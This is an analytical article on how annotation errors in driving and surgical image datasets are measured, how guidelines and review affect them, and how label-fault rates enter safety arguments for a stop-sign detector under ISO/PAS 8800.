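Larson and Leach had to decide, for example, whether a scanned cheque belonged under "budget" or "invoice", because the dataset had cheques in both. They chose "budget", where cheques were more common, and counted every cheque under "invoice" as an error. Their 10.5% therefore measures disagreement with rules they partly had to invent. A carmaker is in a better position because it can derive its rules from what the car has to do, but it still needs the supplier's guideline to work out why labels differ from those rules.

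In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026), engineers at the self-driving company Aurora, compared labels with the factory dimensions of vehicles. They used an AI model to identify each vehicle from camera images and look up its size. The factory widths differed from Aurora's own labels by 8 cm on average and from Waymo's by 25 cm. Aurora's annotators leave small side mirrors out of the box they draw around a vehicle, while Waymo's seem to include them. The box for one Toyota Prius in the Waymo data was 40 cm wider than the car's factory width.

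An auditor using Aurora's rule would mark that box as wrong, although Waymo's annotators may have followed their guideline exactly. The same comparison also found real mistakes, such as a box around a partly hidden Volvo in Aurora's data that was 62 cm too short because the lidar had reached only the rear half of the car. Although the two differences look similar in a list of measurements, the buyer could adjust for mirrors across the whole dataset with one rule, while someone has to look at each partly hidden car individually.

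### Why a list of suspects is not an error rate

Few buyers can spend two years on an audit. The most careful labels in the 2025 KITTI study took nearly four minutes per box, about 104 seconds to create it and 125 to judge what it contained, so buyers have a strong incentive to let software choose what people check. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for doing this on real errors. The best one took detections that matched no existing label and ranked them by the detector's confidence. At the setting that best balanced precision and recall, 28% of the detections it flagged on Cityscapes pointed to real label errors, and it found 44% of all errors. On KITTI, the figures were 57% and 62%.

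These methods help in deciding where to look, but they don't find every error. Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVDC*, used one model to propose suspicious labels and another to judge them, and found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI. In their strict count for the same dataset, Penquitt and colleagues reported 961 missing boxes alone. The two studies counted differently, but a buyer who took 39 as the total would badly underestimate the number of errors.

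Newer tools may find more label errors. The method in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), which trains on deliberately added errors, beat existing methods on both simulated and real errors, but it depends on people choosing the right types of error to add. To estimate the total number of errors, a buyer needs people to check a random sample large enough to support the error rate it wants to claim. Estimates from samples can also be slightly off. Larson and Leach's earlier sample put the error rate at 8.1%, while the full review found 9.0% on the same part of the data, with errors counted the same way.

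A buyer who corrects suspected label errors cheaply also risks adding new ones. In the KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people only whether a box contained a pedestrian. This introduced several hundred new errors, and the team found that low-quality checking added more errors than it removed. Splitting the question in two and asking more people about unclear cases gave better results but cost about twice as much.

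### When reviewers share the annotators' mistake

A model used to check labels can repeat the annotators' mistakes if it learned from the same labels. The best published model on Larson and Leach's document dataset matches 98.8% of the test labels. If about 10.5% of those labels are wrong, as in the whole dataset, the model must match nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Some of these matches may come from memorisation, since 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. Confident learning is little help here, because a model that has learned a mistake will tend to predict the same wrong label.

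Seeing an existing label can also sway people's judgment. In the 2026 study of four datasets, annotators who saw a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO gave it about 17 percentage points more support than those who saw none. The study found no such effect in KITTI, where the classes are probably easier to tell apart. A buyer can reduce this bias by hiding the original labels from reviewers, but that won't help if the reviewers make the same wrong assumption as the annotators.

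One such assumption concerns the timing of lidar scans. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car at motorway speed moves about three metres. The box in a label should show where the car was at one reference moment, but the laser may have hit the car earlier or later. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, concluded that annotators had fitted boxes to the laser points without allowing for this movement.

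The team, which included engineers at the truck maker Traton, studied ten sequences from each of three datasets, two of them public (Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes) and one the company's own. Some boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and the errors grew with speed. The boxes tended to be ahead of the vehicles in Argoverse 2 and behind them in the other two datasets. The team had picked the fastest sequences in Argoverse 2, so errors in the rest of that dataset are probably smaller.

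A reviewer who checks whether each box fits its laser points would approve these boxes. They might also reject a correct box, because a fast car's laser points can lie well outside the box that shows its actual position.

To estimate the effect on test results, Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted the Argoverse 2 test boxes by similar distances. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop almost twice the margin by which it had beaten the previous best detector. Real errors are mostly in the same direction, so a detector could learn them in training and still score well while misjudging the distance to the car in front.

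The team could measure these errors because all three datasets record when the laser hit each point. Most other driving datasets they considered lack the information needed to measure them. A buyer of labels without those times would have to ask the vendor which moment each box refers to and how the annotators handled moving objects.

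## What experiments on medical image labelling show about instructions and review

A vendor could disclose dozens of facts about how it made its labels, and a buyer needs to know which of them are closely related to label quality. Experiments can show this if different people label the same images under different conditions, whereas interviews and audits can't show how a different process would have changed the labels. One of the largest such experiments used video of keyhole surgery.

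### What annotators want and what competitions disclose

Before running that experiment, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) surveyed professional annotators at five companies for *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*. They received 363 responses and kept 298 after removing people who contradicted themselves or failed an attention check. Annotators could tick several causes of problems in their colleagues' daily work, and they ticked unclear guidelines most often, ahead of poor concentration (50%) and poor data (45%). Most also wanted the people who write guidelines to spend more time on them. But annotators have a reason to blame the guidelines rather than their own attention, so their answers are only a starting point.

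The team also checked how often the guidelines are public. Organisers of medical imaging competitions score each entrant's algorithm against labels, and MICCAI, the largest international society in the field, asks them to provide their annotation guideline in a public design document. Engineers read these documents for all 96 competition tasks registered in 2020 and 2021. They excluded 20 tasks for which there was a good reason to keep the guideline secret, such as one whose guideline would have revealed where the organisers had placed unusual objects in the data. Organisers provided no guideline for 58 (76%) of the other 76 tasks.

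This count doesn't separate organisers who kept their guideline private from those who never had one. The difference matters to a safety engineer, who can ask to see a guideline only if one exists. The result also suggests that including a field for the guideline on a form achieves little if organisers can leave it blank.

### Three guidelines for the same images

In the experiment, annotators had to outline every surgical instrument in still frames from the videos. The researchers wrote three versions of the guidelines. The short text had 168 words on seven slides and covered the basic rules. The long text had 446 words on ten slides and added counterexamples and rare cases. The picture version had 961 words on 16 slides, with marked-up example images.

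The instructions differ, for example, in how they cover needles. The short text defines an instrument as a long, rigid object that someone places inside the patient and moves from outside. An annotator could easily think this includes a needle. The long text lists needles as a counterexample, because surgeons move them with another instrument. The picture version adds a frame in which two instruments are coloured in and a red cross marks the needle.

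The researchers chose 234 frames, about half of them by hand to include easy cases and difficulties such as motion blur, poor light and crossing instruments. Each of four annotation companies, and a group of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, labelled every frame four times under each of three guidelines, producing 14,040 labelled images in total. The 156 company annotators labelled 72 images each, and the 708 crowdworkers labelled four each. Each annotator worked with only one guideline, and the researchers answered no questions about the content.

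The researchers compared each outline with a carefully made ground truth using the Dice score. This score is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If an instrument covers 1,000 pixels and an annotator marks 900, 800 of them on the instrument, the score is 1,600 / 1,900 ≈ 0.84. A perfect outline scores 1. An instrument the annotator missed completely scores 0, which they call a severe error.

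Overall, the long text made almost no difference compared with the short text. Across the five providers, severe errors rose by a median of 0.4%, and the median Dice score stayed the same. The change in severe errors ranged from a 32% fall to a 15% rise, so the longer text may have helped some providers.

The picture version reduced severe errors at all five providers, by between 14% and 52% compared with the long text, with a median of 34%. In the team's statistical model, the odds of a severe error with the picture version were 0.37 times those with the short text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). If a quarter of images had a severe error with the short text, about 11% would have one with the pictures. Most of the improvement came on difficult frames. When annotators found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well under either guideline, so the pictures seem to have helped them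 recognise what to label rather than draw it more accurately. That probably matters more for a safety case, since an unlabelled pedestrian is usually worse than a loosely drawn box.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the picture version also had more than twice as many words as the long text, including captions. Extra words alone probably don't explain the result, since the long text achieved so little, but captions that explain a picture may do more than a paragraph without one. The providers also received the guidelines in the same order, with the picture version last. Using new annotators for each guideline kept people from learning between rounds, but a company could still have assigned better staff to a later round.

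The type of provider mattered even more than the guideline. Under the short text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the crowdworkers made 549. The median Dice score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowdworkers. Different drawing tools may explain some of the gap, but about 20% of the crowdworkers' images were spam, drawn with almost no regard for the task just to collect the payment. The companies produced no spam and cost less per image. These results can help a carmaker decide between a company and crowdworkers, but not between professional companies.

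### What the companies' own reviewers changed

Annotation companies normally review labels before delivery, so buyers never see what the review changed. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, obtained the labels from before and after review with the help of a software company whose system exported both. The study covered 34 experienced reviewers at four companies. They could see every image and change any label, and they used the same guideline as the annotators.

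The table shows the share of images with a severe error, which in this study means that the labels omit at least one instrument or include one that isn't there. Each cell gives the share before the review, then the share after it.

| Company | Short text | Long text | Text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| Company 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
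| Company 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| Company 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

Rädsch and colleagues call the improvements from review marginal, if there are any. This is fair for the median Dice score, which rose by less than 2% where it rose at all, but seems too harsh for severe errors at Companies 2 and 3. Reviewers there who had one of the longer guidelines removed between a fifth and a third of these errors, a reduction that would be useful to a developer of a pedestrian detector. At Companies 1 and 4, review achieved almost nothing, and at Company 2 it made the labels worse when the guideline was the short text. The paper doesn't explain why. The reviewers may have filled gaps in the guideline with their own wrong interpretation and applied it to the whole team's work.

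Improving the guideline reduced severe errors more than adding a review did. At every company, unreviewed labels made with the picture version had fewer severe errors (9% to 16%) than reviewed labels made with the short text (17% to 28%). Writing a few slides also costs little compared with paying someone to look at every image again.

A review step is weak evidence unless someone has measured its effect. Company 1's reviewers changed about one image in three and Company 4's about one in ten, yet Company 1's severe errors hardly fell, and Company 4 delivered better labels under both longer guidelines. Company 1 could still truthfully tell a customer that experienced staff had examined every image and corrected a third of them, which would look impressive in a safety case. A high rate of changes can mean thorough reviewers, poor annotators, or reviewers who keep adjusting outlines that were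 good enough.

A buyer could measure the effect of the review by asking for a sample of labels from before and after it and comparing them with its own careful labels. A count of changed images would not be enough, because it does not show whether the changes removed errors or introduced them. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled images had an unlabelled pedestrian before the review and 70 did afterwards. The buyer would know that the review reduced the number of images with this error by 30%, and could also check whether the reviewers introduced any of the errors in those 70 images.

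Even this comparison doesn't show what would happen without a review, because the annotators knew that someone would check their work. If they had known that nobody would, they might have been more careful, or less careful, in which case the review had a benefit that the table doesn't show.

Reviews also worked better on some images than on others. In another round with the picture version, each company labelled 4,050 frames twice. Reviewers were more likely to improve a label when the instruments were poorly lit, crossed each other or were partly hidden. Most complications specific to surgery, such as blood on an instrument, made no significant difference. A vendor with a limited budget could therefore focus its reviews on dark or crowded images, and a buyer should ask how the vendor chose the images it reviewed.

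The two studies are not independent. They use the same 234 frames and 708 crowdworkers, and the 2024 study appears to reuse labels from the first. The company understand.ai, where Rädsch had worked, helped fund both studies and provided the annotations for the first. A company that supplies labels benefits from the finding that professionals do better than crowdworkers, but hardly from the finding that professional review often achieves little.

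### Other facts a buyer might ask for

There seems to be no direct replication on another dataset. The abstract of Rädsch's talk in MIDL's *Medical Data Annotation Practices* (2025) still described the role of instructions and quality assurance as "underexplored". But several recent studies have tested other facts a vendor might disclose.

The evidence that experience improves annotation is mixed. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) found that experience had no significant effect on performance in a laboratory experiment with aerial images. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in images of clear and cloudy water. People who had annotated this kind of dataset before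 agreed more with each other and with the ground truth. But only four of the 14 people who produced the best labels for an image (29%) had done such work, compared with 21% of all participants. A statement that a team has five years' experience is therefore weak evidence of label quality by itself.

It may be more useful to know what annotators learned for the particular project. Libreros, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Influence of Feedback Strategies on Errors in Crowdsourced Annotation*, found that crowdworkers labelling tumour images made fewer errors if they received instant feedback during training and during the task. The feedback held their attention best when it included mistakes that earlier workers had made. *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* describes a kidney surgery dataset whose annotators had to score at least 80%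 in general training and 90% on kidney tasks. A buyer can check whether such a test includes the cases that matter, which is impossible if the supplier states only that "all staff were trained".

Pay and tools also affect labels, though few buyers would think to ask about either. In *Task Configuration Impacts Annotation Quality and Model Training Performance*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2025) found that crowdworkers drew better outlines when paid per object rather than per image, with the same expected total pay. This makes sense, because workers paid per image lose no money by skipping a difficult object. Workers also did better with a paintbrush tool than with tools for drawing polygons or dragging curves.

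The evidence on working time is harder to interpret. Bauchwitz and Cummings found no apparent difference between workers with a three-minute limit and those without one, but three minutes may have been enough for most people. In the underwater study, people who worked at a medium speed did best. I don't think either result shows that annotators who get 20 seconds to label a crowded street have enough time.

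Some vendors might offer a confidence score with each label. In the underwater study, volunteers rated their confidence in every outline from 0 to 100%. These ratings correlated only weakly with quality in clear and moderately cloudy water (Kendall's τ = 0.26, where 1 means that the two always rank labels in the same order), and not at all in very cloudy water. Volunteers who had first seen clearer images labelled the cloudiest ones better than those who started with the cloudy images. However, their average confidence was lower, at about 30% compared with 55%, probably because they had a better idea of what they could be missing.

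Agreement between annotators was a much better guide to quality than confidence. But when nearly everyone missed the same object, as often happened in the far part of the cloudy scenes, combining their answers couldn't recover it. Inter-annotator agreement is still worth disclosing, along with who took part and what they could see.

In the underwater study, the guideline deliberately left open which objects to label, and people chose differently. Of the 79 people who labelled a clear image, 12 outlined the LEGO board that the objects stood on, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. Poor visibility does not explain these differences. A buyer who knew how many years these people had worked, or how confident they were, would still not have known whether the board counted as an object.

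I think a buyer should ask first for the guideline with its example images, then for the test that annotators had to pass and the measured effect of the review. A company's price, size and location deserve less attention, because Rädsch and colleagues found no systematic link between any of them and how much the company's review improved the labels.

### From surgical instruments to pedestrians

Annotators of driving scenes face some of the same difficulties as the people who labelled surgical frames. Objects hide each other, the light is often poor, and the guideline has to cover cases that common sense doesn't settle. For example, one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees complained that a guideline never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant". Pictures of people at different distances and behind different obstacles would probably help here too.

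Annotators already know what a pedestrian looks like, but few will have seen a trocar, the tube through which surgeons insert their instruments. Example images may therefore help little with ordinary pedestrians and much more with unusual cases, such as a rider on a scooter. The picture version of the guidelines was also short, at 16 slides, which an annotator can read in a few minutes and remember. The experiment doesn't show whether adding pictures to a 140-page guideline would have a similar effect. I expect pictures would reduce severe errors in driving data too, but I wouldn't put a 34% reduction into a safety case for a car.

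Objects are also much rarer in some driving data than instruments are in surgical video. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues found that annotators performed worse in areas with few objects to find. If this holds for roads, a vendor's error rate from busy city streets could understate its error rate on a country road where a pedestrian appears once an hour.

The Dice score would also need replacing. In his dissertation, *Methods, Models and Metrics for Annotation Error Assessment in Image Segmentation* (2025), Bauchwitz points out that the usual measures count pixels and ignore where on the object an error lies. If one label for a truck is half a metre too short at the front and another is half a metre too short at the back, both overlap the correct box equally well, but the second is worse for a car following the truck because it puts the truck's back in the wrong place.

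*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) provides some direct evidence from driving images. In a randomised experiment, 120 people worked on bounding boxes in images from the KITTI dataset. One group used a standard interface, and the other was also shown where the detector's estimate of a box's position was uncertain. The group shown the uncertainty produced better boxes. The effect was 0.4 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from that group would do better than one from the standard group about 61% of the time. This result fits the surgical finding that review works best when it concentrates on difficult cases, although a detector can only provide uncertainty estimates for objects it has found.

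Annotators may also fail to follow a good guideline. *CorrMem* (2026), which presents a method for making outlines consistent with a guideline, uses 101 Waymo images selected by other researchers. Those researchers chose images whose labels strictly follow Waymo's rules and had to leave out labels that deviate from them. A carmaker that receives a guideline from its supplier should therefore ask how often the labels follow it, especially for pedestrians, where the rules tend to be complicated.

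A carmaker could also run a smaller version of the surgical experiment on a few hundred of its own images, including plenty of scooter riders, wheelchair users and half-hidden people. One group of annotators would use the current guideline and another a version with example pictures, and the supplier would save the labels from before and after review. The carmaker would then know how much the example pictures and the review each improve the labels for the people its car most needs to detect.

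## How label errors enter the safety argument for a stop-sign detector

A carmaker that has measured the error rate of its labels still has to decide what that rate means for its safety case. An error rate of 0.1% may hardly matter, or it may account for half of the failures the carmaker can accept. Two worked examples about stop signs help with this decision. One derives a rule for drawing bounding boxes from a safety requirement, step by step, and the other includes label errors in the calculation of how often a detector fails.

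### From missed signs to a rule for boxes

In January 2025 BSI, the British standards body, published an example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic-sign detector from its safety requirements to its tests. Its method is similar to that of the AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins co-wrote.

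Engineers first work out how many stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, then account for how many it is likely to pass. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but suppose a car passes 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles and may miss one every 10,000 miles. It would pass 500 signs in 10,000 miles, so it may miss one in 500, or 0.2%.

The camera records each sign in many frames, so the car can miss a sign in some of them and still stop. How many frames it can miss depends on the frame rate and on how the software combines the frames. The distance at which the car must detect the sign depends on its top speed and its braking on a bad road. Hawkins concludes that the component must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. The detected position must also be within 1.2 metres of the true one. A separate requirement limits false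 detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

Test software compares boxes in pixels rather than metres. Hawkins therefore combines the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and expects the developer to justify that threshold. The detector must also reach 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or half hidden.

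The next step is to set requirements for the data. One is that every box must contain the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it. Paterson and colleagues use the same rule. It matters for safety because the car's software may estimate distance from the width of a sign. If the detector has learned from boxes around only the visible part, a half-hidden sign 40 metres away would seem to be 80 metres away.

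Hawkins cites training and checking as evidence that the labels follow this rule. All annotators were trained before they started, particularly on partly hidden signs, and reviewers checked a random sample of the boxes. The detector has to score 0.90, and that score depends on the labels, but Hawkins sets no sample size for the check and no limit on how many boxes may be wrong. An assessor couldn't tell from this evidence whether the reviewers looked at 50 boxes or 5,000. The example is a demonstration, and a real safety case would presumably include such figures, but a developer who copied the example closely would leave them out.

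### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a dataset

The 172-page specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. In the introduction to the final draft, ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project. The specification is therefore unlikely to set a limit on how many labels may be wrong.

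The rules require developers to manage data as a safety matter. As Hawkins summarises them, a developer has to define a lifecycle for its datasets that runs from gathering and creating data to verification, validation and maintenance. Within it, the developer analyses what could be wrong with the data, why, and whether the problem could violate a safety requirement. The developer then writes dataset requirements to prevent or mitigate these problems, and has to keep those requirements traceable to the AI system's safety requirements.

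Traceability is most useful when something changes. Suppose the carmaker increases the required detection distance from 80 to 100 metres. A safety engineer who follows the links from this requirement might find a labelling rule that lets annotators skip signs below a certain size. If signs 90 metres away are that small, someone has to label them before the developer can test the detector at the new distance. But if an annotation company wrote the rule and keeps its guideline private, the links end at the carmaker's annotation specification, and the engineer has to know enough to ask about small signs.

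ISO decided in February 2026 to revise the specification. In October it registered two projects for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology and leaves methods such as machine learning to later parts, so any detailed rules on labels will probably appear in those later parts. In June 2026 ISO also started work on two reports, one about applying the specification to automotive use cases and one called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. All these projects are at an early stage, so developers still work from the 2024 edition.

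### Dataset requirements with a pass mark

Researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm have tried to turn these duties into pass-or-fail requirements for datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses the V-shaped lifecycle recommended in ISO/PAS 8800, which links a dataset's requirements and design to later checks.

Engineers can use established methods of safety analysis to find out what a dataset needs. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to whatever they are analysing. For stop-sign labels, these words might suggest a sign without a box, a box around only part of a sign, and a box with the wrong class. Engineers can also draw a fault tree, which starts from a hazard, such as a car driving through a junction without stopping, and works back to possible causes in the data.

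Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of requirements with tests. One requires a dataset for training and validation to contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. Another accepts pedestrians only if at most 70% of the person is hidden. A pedestrian correctly labelled as 70.0% hidden passes, but one labelled as 70.1% hidden fails, as does one wrongly labelled as 70.0% hidden. Reviewers also check that each requirement is unambiguous and that they can trace it to a requirement for the AI system.

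These tests are clear, and software could run some of them automatically. But a count of annotated images doesn't show whether the annotations are right. The annotations for all 11,000 images could omit every stop sign behind a tree. The test for hidden pedestrians depends on correct labels, but nobody can tell by eye whether a bush hides 70.0% or 70.1% of a person. That precision is realistic only in simulated images, where software can calculate how much of the person is hidden.

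Public datasets don't help much with label accuracy either. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the evidence for label accuracy in KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's dataset as only partial, because the publications they reviewed did not report quantified audits of the labels.

In the same style, a developer could require that at most 0.1% of images with a stop sign have a faulty label. This would fill the gap in the BSI example, but the developer would have to justify choosing 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01%.

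### Adding label faults to the failure rate

A calculation by researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, can provide that justification. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a component that decides whether an image contains a stop sign. The component fails dangerously if it misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The developer has to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of such a failure is at most 0.2%.

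Let F mean that the component misses a real stop sign, C that the test counts a miss, and L that the label is faulty. The test may count some real misses and overlook others, so:

P(F) = P(F and C) + P(F and not C)

P(F and C) can't be larger than P(C), the probability that the test counts a miss. P(F and not C) is the probability of a real miss that the test overlooks. If the label were correct, the scoring software would have counted that miss, so the label must be faulty, and P(F and not C) can't be larger than P(L). This gives:

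P(F) ≤ P(C) + P(L)

The true failure probability is therefore at most the failure probability measured on the dataset plus the probability of a label fault.

Kläs and colleagues apply this to a test with 100,000 images of stop signs. If the component missed exactly 0.2% of signs, it would miss 200 on average, but could miss fewer in a given test by chance. To be 99.99% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, the developer needs to count fewer than 149 misses, assuming every label is correct. If 0.1% of labels are faulty, the developer has to show that the measured rate is no higher than the remaining 0.1%, which means fewer than 64 misses.

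The first two rows of the table are from Kläs and colleagues. The others apply the same method to higher rates of label faults.

| Faulty labels | Left for measured failures | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | Fewer than 149 |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | Fewer than 64 |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | Fewer than 26 |
| 0.19% | 0.01% | None |
| 0.20% or more | Nothing | No result is good enough |

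If the label-fault rate is as high as the target, even a component that matches every label fails. Testing more images does not help, since the uncertainty from the labels stays the same however large the dataset is. The developer needs better labels, or better evidence about the labels it already has. A target of 0.2% demands very accurate labels, given that Northcutt and colleagues found an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels in widely used test sets.

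Label faults can also cancel the benefit of other safety measures. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component sometimes runs outside the conditions it was built for, for example after a car crosses from Germany into France. This assumption lowers the acceptable failure rate in the test from 0.20% to 0.15%. Two safeguards, software that detects some failures while the car is driving and a GPS check for border crossings, raise it to 0.25%. Subtracting 0.1 percentage points for faulty labels brings it back to 0.15%.

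The same labels would matter much less under the BSI requirement. A detector that has to succeed in 95% of frames may fail in 5%, and a label-fault rate of 0.1% reduces this allowance only to 4.9%. Even a rate of 2% would leave 3%. But mean average precision is not a failure probability, so the developer would have to count missed frames separately to use the bound. The looser requirement is also adequate only if the car doesn't miss the same sign in frame after frame. A detector that has never learned to recognise signs behind branches may well do that, and the developer would then need a strict limit on missed signs as well as missed frames.

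### How many labels to check again

Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of labels are faulty. They don't work out how many labels a developer would have to re-check to support this figure, so the sample sizes below are a separate calculation.

If a share p of all labels is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n labels contains no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants this chance to be no larger than α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.0001 for 99.99%. For small p, the required sample is approximately:

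n ≥ −ln(α) / p

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses the same formula to calculate how far a self-driving car would have to drive without a fatal accident to show that it is safe enough. For labels, with p = 0.001, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 labels for 95% confidence and about 9,200 for 99.99%, and find no faults. A sample of 300 labels with no faults gives a limit of about 1%, which would be five times the whole target in this example.

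Checking 9,200 images is practical if reviewers only have to decide whether each one shows a stop sign, which takes about 26 hours at ten seconds per image. Finding no faults is harder. If the true fault rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 9,200 has only a 1% chance of containing no faults. For a 90% chance, no more than about one label in 87,000 can be faulty. A developer should therefore choose a larger sample in advance and allow for some faults. Allowing one fault would require about 4,700 labels at 95% confidence or 11,800 at 99.99%. Adding labels only after finding a fault would be a mistake, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck.

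The developer also has to combine the confidence in the labels with the confidence in the test. Suppose the limit on measured failures holds with 99.99% confidence and the limit on label faults with 95%. The chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 0.01% + 5% = 5.01%, so the developer can claim only 94.99% confidence in the total. Using 99.99% for both gives at least 99.98%. To keep 99.99% overall, the developer could use 99.995% for each, which takes about 9,900 clean labels and lowers the number of allowed misses by only one or two. A safety case that took the 0.1% limit from a 3,000-label check would be wrong to claim 99.99% overall.

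Kläs and colleagues point out that a test for missed stop signs needs only images that contain one. But if the developer picks these images by their labels, it leaves out every sign that the annotators overlooked. The test then can't count a miss when the component overlooks the same sign. If an image is wrongly labelled as containing a sign, the test counts a miss when the component correctly reports nothing. The developer should find images with stop signs independently of the labels, for example by using a map of junctions. Random frames would also work, but if only one in 100 shows a stop sign, reviewers would have to look at about 300,000 frames to find 3,000 signs.

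The formulas also treat images as independent, even when they are consecutive video frames. An annotator who overlooks a sign in one frame may easily overlook it in the next, and so may the detector. If 100,000 images show 5,000 signs in 20 frames each, the test may in the worst case be no more informative than one on 5,000 independent images. Even with perfect labels, the component could then meet the 0.2% target only if it missed no signs, and with 0.1% of labels faulty it could not meet the target. Kläs and colleagues mention this correlation as a threat to the result but leave it out of their calculation.

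### Whether a faulty label hides a failure

The bound assumes that every faulty label hides a missed sign. This is safe, but it may be far too pessimistic. In the scene that Kang and colleagues searched exhaustively, a detection model must have found at least the 18 unlabelled objects that Fixy ranked highly, so at most six of the 24 label faults could have hidden an object that the model missed completely. This evidence comes from only one scene.

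Kläs and colleagues reject the assumption that the component fails as often on images with faulty labels as on others, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the component too. A developer might prefer that assumption because, with 100 faulty labels and a failure rate of 0.2%, it would add only 0.2 hidden misses to the total, whereas the bound adds 100. Kläs and colleagues are probably right about a sign in fog or behind a branch, but they are less likely to be right about an obvious sign that a hurried annotator overlooked.

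The developer could measure where the component falls between these extremes by running it on images whose labels turned out to be faulty. If the developer could show that at most half of the faults hide a miss, it would subtract 0.05% instead of 0.1%, and the number of allowed misses would rise from 63 to about 105. This requires many known faults, so it can't be done if the re-check finds none. The developer would also have to repeat the measurement for every new version of the component, while a limit on the label-fault rate applies to all versions.

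Cleaning the dataset can make the pessimistic assumption more realistic. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents software that helps data scientists document this work for a safety case. In its traffic-sign example, confident learning flags suspicious labels, and people check and correct them. A notebook records the steps, the model and data versions, and a conclusion about what the result contributes to the safety case. An assessor can rerun the code, which is better than having only a statement that someone reviewed the labels.

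Northcutt and colleagues explain that confident learning can overlook a label error when the model gives the correct class too low a probability. Suppose annotators left two stop signs unlabelled, one in plain view and one behind a branch. The model recognises the sign in plain view, so the missing label is flagged and someone adds it. The model misses the sign behind the branch, so that error stays in the dataset. If the component under test misses the same kind of sign, the clean-up has corrected only the harmless error, and the remaining one still hides the component's failure.

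Jöckel and colleagues separate finding label faults from estimating how many remain. Correcting the faults found supports an argument that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. To bound the number of remaining faults, the developer needs a fresh random sample from the corrected dataset. Kläs and colleagues doubt that correcting faults would be enough on its own. In their experience, and that of practitioners they talked to, making labels good enough to make the remaining faults negligible would usually cost far more than is reasonable.

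### Mistakes that annotators share

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the fault rate from agreement between several annotators or from repeated measurements. This estimate misses any fault that a bad guideline causes in every annotator's labels.

These shared faults can decide whether the component passes. Suppose two annotators work independently and each overlooks 0.1% of stop signs. They disagree on about 0.2% of the images, and the developer correctly infers a fault rate of about 0.1%. Now suppose another 0.2% of the signs are boards that road workers hold up to stop traffic. Both annotators leave these unlabelled because the guideline covers only signs on posts. They still disagree on about 0.2% of the images, so the estimate is still 0.1%, but the true rate is now about 0.3%. The safety case would allow up to 63 misses, although at this fault rate no test result could support the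 0.2% target.

Reviewers who re-checked 9,200 labels under the same guideline would miss the boards too, and the developer would report a label error rate of at most 0.1% with 99.99% confidence. That confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for a mistake in the guideline, so a larger sample would make the wrong figure look more certain.

Agreement is also weaker evidence that labels are correct if the second annotator could see the first one's labels. Suppose the first annotator overlooks 0.1% of signs and the second notices only half of these mistakes. The two then disagree on 0.05% of signs. A developer who assumed they had worked independently would estimate a fault rate of 0.025% per annotator, a quarter of the first annotator's real rate. The developer can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether the second annotator worked blind, so a supplier that reports the figure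 should also disclose this.

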